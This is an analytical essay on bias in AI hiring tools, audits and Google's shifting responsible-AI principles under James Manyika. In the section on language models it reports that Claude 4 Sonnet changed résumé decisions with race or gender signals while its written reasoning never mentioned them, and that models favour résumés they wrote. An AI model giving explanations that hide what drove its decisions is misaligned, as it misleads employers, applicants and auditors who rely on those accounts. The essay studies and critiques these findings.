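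The published audits are also less reassuring than they look. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.84. If it also rejected 200 women who did not state their sex, the true ratio would be 0.70.

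Pooling data across jobs can hide even more. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another. Each job has a ratio of 0.5, but the combined figures are 75 of 200 for both sexes, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because the worked example in that guidance appears to pool data from different positions and even different employers.

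Among the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. That figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have good reason to keep them private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fines under the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

Audits are still worth doing, because a company can examine its own tools job by job, with much better data than an outsider has. New York's experience shows the risk of letting the audited company largely control an audit's scope and publication.

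The article's other process advice, to use technical toolkits, has also run into difficulties. It recommends IBM's Fairness 360, which Gaudeul and colleagues tried when building their fair system. They could not get satisfactory results while protecting both gender and nationality, so they removed both from the inputs. The hiring model's accuracy fell from 91.3 to 84.5 percent.

### Better data or different programmers?

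Two of the six steps, more data and a more diverse field, imply different ideas about where bias comes from. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, compared them in an experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found in a job application. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew, and checked whether the predictions changed when they changed only a person's gender.

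One group of engineers received training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often do. A second received data without this flaw. A third got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. A fourth got both of these and a short guide to correcting for the missing people.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of good data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing scatter rather than bias. The guide helped the engineers who understood it, but most did not, and they wrote worse programs than those who had only the reminder.

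Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores for implicit bias wrote less biased programs. Only about 5 percent of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment could not reveal much about them. But it did find an advantage in mixing people. Two men's errors tended to resemble each other, while a man's and a woman's did not. If two programs have errors of the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

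σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Averaging removes half of the variance when there is no correlation, but only a tenth when the correlation is 0.8. It does not remove a bias that both programs share, so it improves accuracy but not necessarily fairness.

The experiment strongly supports the advice to provide better data. It supports diversity more narrowly, which fits the June paper's doubts about trusting a decision because a mixed group made it. Manyika, Silberg and Presten want to diversify the field for a different reason, which Cowgill and colleagues did not test: a diverse community would be better at anticipating bias and engaging the people affected. The engineers in the experiment worked alone on an assigned task, so nobody had the chance to object to the task itself, as someone might have objected to predicting patients' costs instead of their illness.

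### Language models in hiring

The case for following and funding research is strongest in hiring, where software now often includes large language models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested several models on real résumés, with names changed to suggest a different race or sex. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

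Reading the models' explanations did not expose the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This weakens the hope expressed in the article that explanations will show what led a model to a decision, at least when the model writes the explanation itself.

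Changing the models' internal workings was much more effective. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks took the average list for text about one group and for text about another, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race or gender. They then moved every list to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint between the groups. If one group averages 6 along the direction and the other 2, every list is set to 4 along it and is otherwise unchanged. Bias fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

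The edit also worked when the clue to race was a college rather than a name. But the researchers had to find the bias by swapping names and counting interviews, and looking inside the models helped only with reducing it. They also edited only models whose internals anyone can download. An employer that rents a closed model can run the name test, but only the model's owner can make such an edit.

Other research has found bias in the opposite direction. The University of Washington reports that three language models favoured white-associated names 85 percent of the time and never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) also stresses discrimination against Black men. The difference may come from the method. Those models ranked résumés by how closely they matched a job description, while Karvonen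 and Marks asked chatbots for a decision and told them not to discriminate. An executive who had read only one of these studies could easily correct for the wrong bias, so companies need to test their own system in the setting where they use it.

Audits also need to cover more than race and sex. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. A New York audit would not test for this, since it covers only race, ethnicity and sex.

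### Voluntary steps and legal duties

All six steps are voluntary for executives, and none mentions the law. The broader June paper refers to legal frameworks and advises engaging the communities that a system affects. The October article mentions those communities only when it says that a more diverse AI field would be better at engaging them.

The omission is defensible because the article is short and addresses executives, who can act before legislators do. But the European Union's data protection rules already gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, a right relevant to the article's question about where full automation is permissible.

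Because the article leaves out the law, it also misses a legal risk in its advice. A company that audits itself and finds discrimination has produced evidence that others can use against it in court. Wright and colleagues point out that no US federal body has promised to protect employers who publish audits under a local law. A company that follows the article's advice may therefore take on more legal risk than a competitor that never audits itself. This seems to me the best argument for making audits compulsory, although in New York, where companies can avoid the requirement in so many ways, they still have an incentive not to audit.

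Legal duties can also rest on doubtful assumptions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Yet the European Commission (2025) concluded from its experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Job applicants have gained little from disclosure so far. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, they cannot realistically be expected to find and use New York's notices and audits. Even an applicant who finds a worrying audit cannot sue under the city's law, and the employer usually has no duty to offer to assess them without the tool.

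## Fairness in Manyika's wider view of responsible AI, 2022 to 2026

In 2019 Manyika was advising companies about bias. In January 2022 he joined Google, which builds AI systems, as its first senior vice president for technology and society, and he now also runs its research and labs operations. His views on fairness barely changed at first, and he set them out again in April 2022 in an interview and an essay published a day apart. Since then he has talked less about whether AI treats people fairly and more about whether people have access to it.

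### How society gathers its data

Manyika gave the interview to Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, which published the transcript. He counts bias among the faults likely to erode public trust in AI, along with toxic outputs, decisions nobody can explain, and failures on cases unlike the training data. But trust is not a reliable sign of fairness, since St George's trusted its admissions program for years while the program discriminated.

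Manyika says that when AI systems are biased, "often the issue is actually not the algorithms" but how society has set itself up to gather data. One of his examples is policing, where there is too much data about some places because officers patrol them more. Suppose residents commit 100 offences in each of two neighbourhoods, and the police detect 20 in the first and 10 in the second. A model that learns from arrests will rate the first neighbourhood twice as dangerous as the second.

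Lenders have too little data about people "off the financial grid". Suppose two-thirds of a group would each repay a loan with 95 percent probability and the rest with 50 percent, and a bank lends to anyone at 90 percent or above. If the bank has full records, it can tell the two kinds of people apart and lends to the two-thirds who are likely to repay. If it has no records, it has to judge everyone by the group's average of 80 percent, so nobody gets a loan.

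Both examples are sound, but blaming "society" is too vague. A company that trains a model on arrest records has chosen to use them. The American hospital program that predicted patients' costs went wrong because someone chose the wrong thing to predict, and gathering better data would not have helped. Manyika does add that developers should check their algorithms for bias and take care with their data.

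Hoffman suggested that putting a decision into software makes its bias easier to fix. Manyika first acknowledged the opposite worry, that algorithms tend to be "formalizers and amplifiers". If every judge relies on the same faulty program, the fault affects every defendant, and none can avoid it by appearing before a different judge, as they might with one prejudiced judge. Hoffman still has a point, because if somebody tests the program, they can find the fault and remove it everywhere with one correction.

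Manyika also told Hoffman, "I don't think we've ever fully defined fairness." He mentioned a paper that lists 21 definitions and repeated the 2019 argument that people accept a proper procedure or a suitably mixed group in place of a fair result. The problem is that the definitions conflict, not that there are too few. Hoffman said the conflict lasts because each group prefers the definition that favours it. Northpointe, for instance, defended COMPAS using the measure on which the tool did well.

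To reduce bias, Manyika recommended tools that search datasets for it, language models that check other models' outputs, and a wider mix of people in development, particularly from different disciplines. He said the right mix depends on the setting, and that health care needs a different one from ordinary commerce. He also praised Chiappa's work on counterfactual fairness, which he said asks, "If we took this part out, could we have made a different prediction?" This description is loose, because taking a variable out is the method that fails in the car insurance example.

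### What "getting AI right" means

The essay, *Getting AI Right* (Manyika, 2022), introduces an issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that Manyika edited. It turns on a thought experiment he adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It is 2050, and people generally agree that AI has been hugely beneficial. What happened? Manyika sorts the things that must have gone right into four groups:

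1. AI became powerful enough to be useful, yet safe. It did not cause or worsen harms to individuals or groups, and it earned public trust.
2. People used it where it could contribute most, such as health and climate, with good results "for all people".
3. Companies and governments developed, used and governed it responsibly despite intense competition.
4. Society adapted its institutions to living with powerful machines.

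Bias, as the 2019 articles use the term, belongs to the first group. The second group concerns who benefits from AI, which Manyika stresses heavily: "The all is all-important." An AI system can do well on one and badly on the other. A hiring program could treat every applicant alike while its profits go to a few companies in a few countries, and a free medical tool could reach everyone yet make more mistakes for some groups.

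Manyika's main claim about fairness is that trying to remove bias, or to write fairness into code, may lead society to reconsider what it means by "fair". His reasoning is probably that a selection panel can agree to be fair without agreeing on what that means, while a programmer has to choose which groups to compare, which errors to count and how large a gap to tolerate. Each choice can start an argument, as happened in the dispute over COMPAS, where people who had never heard of predictive parity ended up disagreeing about it.

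Coding forces whoever writes the code to choose a definition of fairness, but society examines that choice only if it becomes public. The committee that reviewed Franglen's program found nothing in it to discuss, and a company today can choose a definition in a private meeting and never publish it. In another essay in the issue, as Manyika summarises it, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal argues that AI systems that leave people without representation or participation invite the same distrust as political systems that do so.

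In the essay, Manyika also broadens the 2019 question of when a system is fair enough to use into the question of when AI is good enough. He suggests asking "compared to what?" and offers the best human, the average human and a randomly chosen one as possible standards, but does not pick one. Though he was in his first months at Google when the essay was published, he ends by complaining that the world puts too much effort and money into commercial uses of AI and not enough into the other things it must get right.

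### Gebru's dismissal and the risks of language models

The essay cites Timnit Gebru's research three times, including the face-analysis study that the 2019 articles used. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics group until Google fired her in 2020. According to *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune article, the dispute began when the company refused to let her team publish a paper on ethical concerns about large language models. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the company handled the matter. Months later, Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the group's other head.

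Manyika was still at McKinsey at the time. He told Kahn that it was "unfortunate that Timnit Gebru ended up leaving Google under the circumstances" and that "perhaps it could have been handled differently". These remarks concern how she left and don't address whether Google should have allowed the paper. That is the harder question for someone who had advised companies to set up red teams and outside audits, because critics inside a company can't do much good if it can stop them from publishing what they find.

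In the same interview, Manyika disagreed with calls to stop building very large language models. He said that about half of people's concerns about technology are "really complications of society itself". He also said that it would have been extremely hard to translate languages with little digitised text, such as Luganda and Quechua, without such models. He added that Google filtered its models' outputs, and that people had flagged toxic language in less than 0.01 percent of responses from LaMDA, then its most advanced chatbot.

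That rate, under one response in 10,000, is reassuring about insults but not about discrimination, because a user who reads one polite rejection can't tell whether the model would have accepted the same application from a man. Detecting that difference requires a name-swapping test like the one Karvonen and Marks ran.

Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023) raised the departures from Google's ethics team and asked how the public could trust the company's products. Manyika praised the amount of internal debate, saying that half of Google's staff thought the company was moving too fast and half too slowly. He conceded that it did not always get things right. But an even split among employees does not make the pace correct, and outsiders cannot inspect the debate.

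### Bias as a risk and as a target

In 2023 Manyika signed Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)* with Pichai, Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and Marian Croak. Like the 2019 articles, the paper describes AI as able to both reduce bias and worsen it. The benefits it lists include AI's ability to "help identify and mitigate societal biases and structural inequities", and the risks include that AI "creates or amplifies negative societal biases and harms", with discrimination as the example.

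These claims don't contradict each other, since the same technology can do either. But the support for the benefit is thin. The list of benefits links to a post about using AI to study 12 years of representation on television, and to Manyika's *Dædalus* essay. Counting who appears on television can reveal a bias, but someone has to act on the results to reduce it. The bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues would have been better evidence, because it concerned actual decisions about people.

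The paper defines "getting AI right" as delivering widely accessible benefits while mitigating risks, and calls this a collective effort. This definition is much shorter than the list in *Dædalus*. It keeps the idea of benefits for everyone but leaves out the suggestion that society might have to rethink what it means by fair. Google also describes its aim as "help shape but don't slow down innovation". The October 2019 article had raised the question of when a system is fair enough to release, and any serious answer must sometimes mean delaying release.

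In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from generating images of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google did this because it had tuned the app to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

### What happened to Google's principle on bias

Google published seven AI principles in 2018 and called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products. The second was "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias." Under it, Google wrote that algorithms and datasets can "reflect, reinforce, or reduce unfair biases", which became the core of the argument Manyika published a year later. A later version, Google's *AI Principles*, kept the text of this principle word for word.

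In February 2025 Google replaced its seven *AI Principles* with three: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Under the second, Google promises to use careful design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to limit harm and "avoid unfair bias".

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of bias | One of seven principles | Last words of one of 11 bullets |
| Characteristics named | Race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, political or religious belief | None |
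| Difficulty of telling fair from unfair bias | Acknowledged | Not mentioned |
| Means of avoiding bias | None given | Design, testing, monitoring, safeguards |
| Explanations and appeals | Promised where appropriate | Not mentioned, though "feedback mechanisms" are |

Manyika and Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the change in Google's post *Responsible AI*. Their reasons were the spread of AI, the growth of international standards and a global competition in which they believe democracies should lead. The post names equality as a democratic value but never mentions bias or fairness. Its summary of the previous year's testing refers to benchmarks for safety, privacy and security.

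One can read the new wording as making the commitment part of a broader process. The 2025 text links avoiding bias to work that engineers do at every stage, whereas the 2018 principle gave no method. A company can also avoid bias without a separate heading for it, and the old heading did not guarantee that anyone tested for bias.

The other reading is that Google weakened the commitment, and this seems right as far as the wording goes. A reviewer with the 2018 list could ask whether anyone had checked a product for bias related to nationality or disability. The 2025 clause gives no such list, so a team can decide for itself which biases count. The missing promise of explanations and appeals also matters, because Manyika and Silberg warned in June 2019 that an unbiased system could still be unfair if it offered neither.

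A separate rule on bias can also catch unfairness that weighing total benefits against total risks can miss. Both versions of the principles include such a weighing, and a tool that helps 95 people and unjustly turns away five could easily pass it. A reviewer can still flag that tool under the 2025 clause, but with less guidance.

The principles can't show whether Google's practice changed. Error rates by group, published for the same products before and after 2025, would be much better evidence.

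Critics mostly objected that the new principles dropped Google's 2018 promises not to build weapons or surveillance technology that violates international norms. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy organisation EPIC, attacks that change and does not discuss the principle on bias. The subjects overlap, because the surveillance tools that worry EPIC include facial recognition and predictive policing, both familiar cases of biased AI.

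### The 2026 responsibility report

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its annual review of its work on responsible AI, does not use the words "bias" or "fairness". It concentrates on AI agents and on severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation. Google's content policies cover child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. The company says its Gemini 3 model flatters users less and better resists hidden malicious instructions and cyber misuse.

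The omission doesn't prove that Google has stopped testing for bias. Reviewers still check products before launch against the AI principles, which include the clause on unfair bias. But the report has no information on whether Gemini treats men and women alike.

The aim of a more diverse profession has also faded. Manyika's *Dædalus* essay called the lack of diversity in AI an important gap, and the 2023 paper called for "a larger and more diverse community of AI practitioners". The 2025 principles contain no such aim. The 2026 report calls for a diverse network of outside researchers, but their role is to look for security flaws.

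"Equity" appears once in the report, in an account of software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The software has supported nearly a million screenings, and an Australian institute now uses it for rural Aboriginal communities. Google treats equity here as a matter of who the screening reaches. It tested the software on patients in India and Thailand before the rollout there, a sensible precaution against unrepresentative data, but the report includes no accuracy figures for any group.

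### From bias to access

Manyika's public statements have moved the same way. In March 2025 he discussed AI in rich and poor countries with the president of the World Bank for Google's *Creating Digital Pathways for All* (2025). In September 2026 he spoke about diagnostics and translation for people outside the United States and Europe, according to *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026). A Google post from the same month, *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* (Manyika, 2026), has the summary "The true measure of AI is who it helps."

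The fullest recent account of his views is a May 2026 Platformer interview, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. Most of it is about jobs. He expects some to disappear, others to grow and many more to change, and he offered to bet against forecasts that AI will soon eliminate half of all jobs. On inequality, he said that "there's no law of economics or nature" ensuring that everybody will benefit. He proposed cheaper and openly available models, support for more languages, tools for people with disabilities, training, and help for workers who have to change occupation. Neither he nor the interviewer, Casey Newton, brought up biased decisions.

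Newton asked about *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the United Nations advisory body that Manyika co-chaired. Manyika said the body's members agreed that AI should rest on human rights and international law, and that everyone should be able to take part in developing and using it. Members from poorer countries insisted on adding a risk they called "missed use", the harm people suffer when they go without AI that could have helped them. He gave the example of places with few specialist doctors. When people tell him that AI is not good enough, he asks "compared to what?", as he did in 2022.

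In 2019 Manyika asked whether algorithms treated people more fairly than prejudiced judges and recruiters did. He still compares AI with the alternative, but now the alternative is often no expert at all, and almost any working system is better than that. Suppose a screening program finds 90 percent of eye disease in city patients and 70 percent in a remote community where the local clinic used to find 30 percent. The remote patients are far better off with the program, but it still serves them less well than city patients, perhaps because the training data included few people like them. Nobody will notice this gap unless someone measures accuracy in each group. Missed use is a real harm and a good reason to deploy such a program quickly, but it doesn't justify skipping that measurement.

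Manyika has become firmer on regulation. The six steps of October 2019 were all voluntary. In 2022 he told Hoffman that pressure from other companies would help but that "clearer rules of the road" might eventually be necessary. By October 2026 he was saying that AI is "too important not to regulate", as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*. The dangers Kanchwala mentions in this context are existential risk and AI whose abilities advance faster than the management of its risks.
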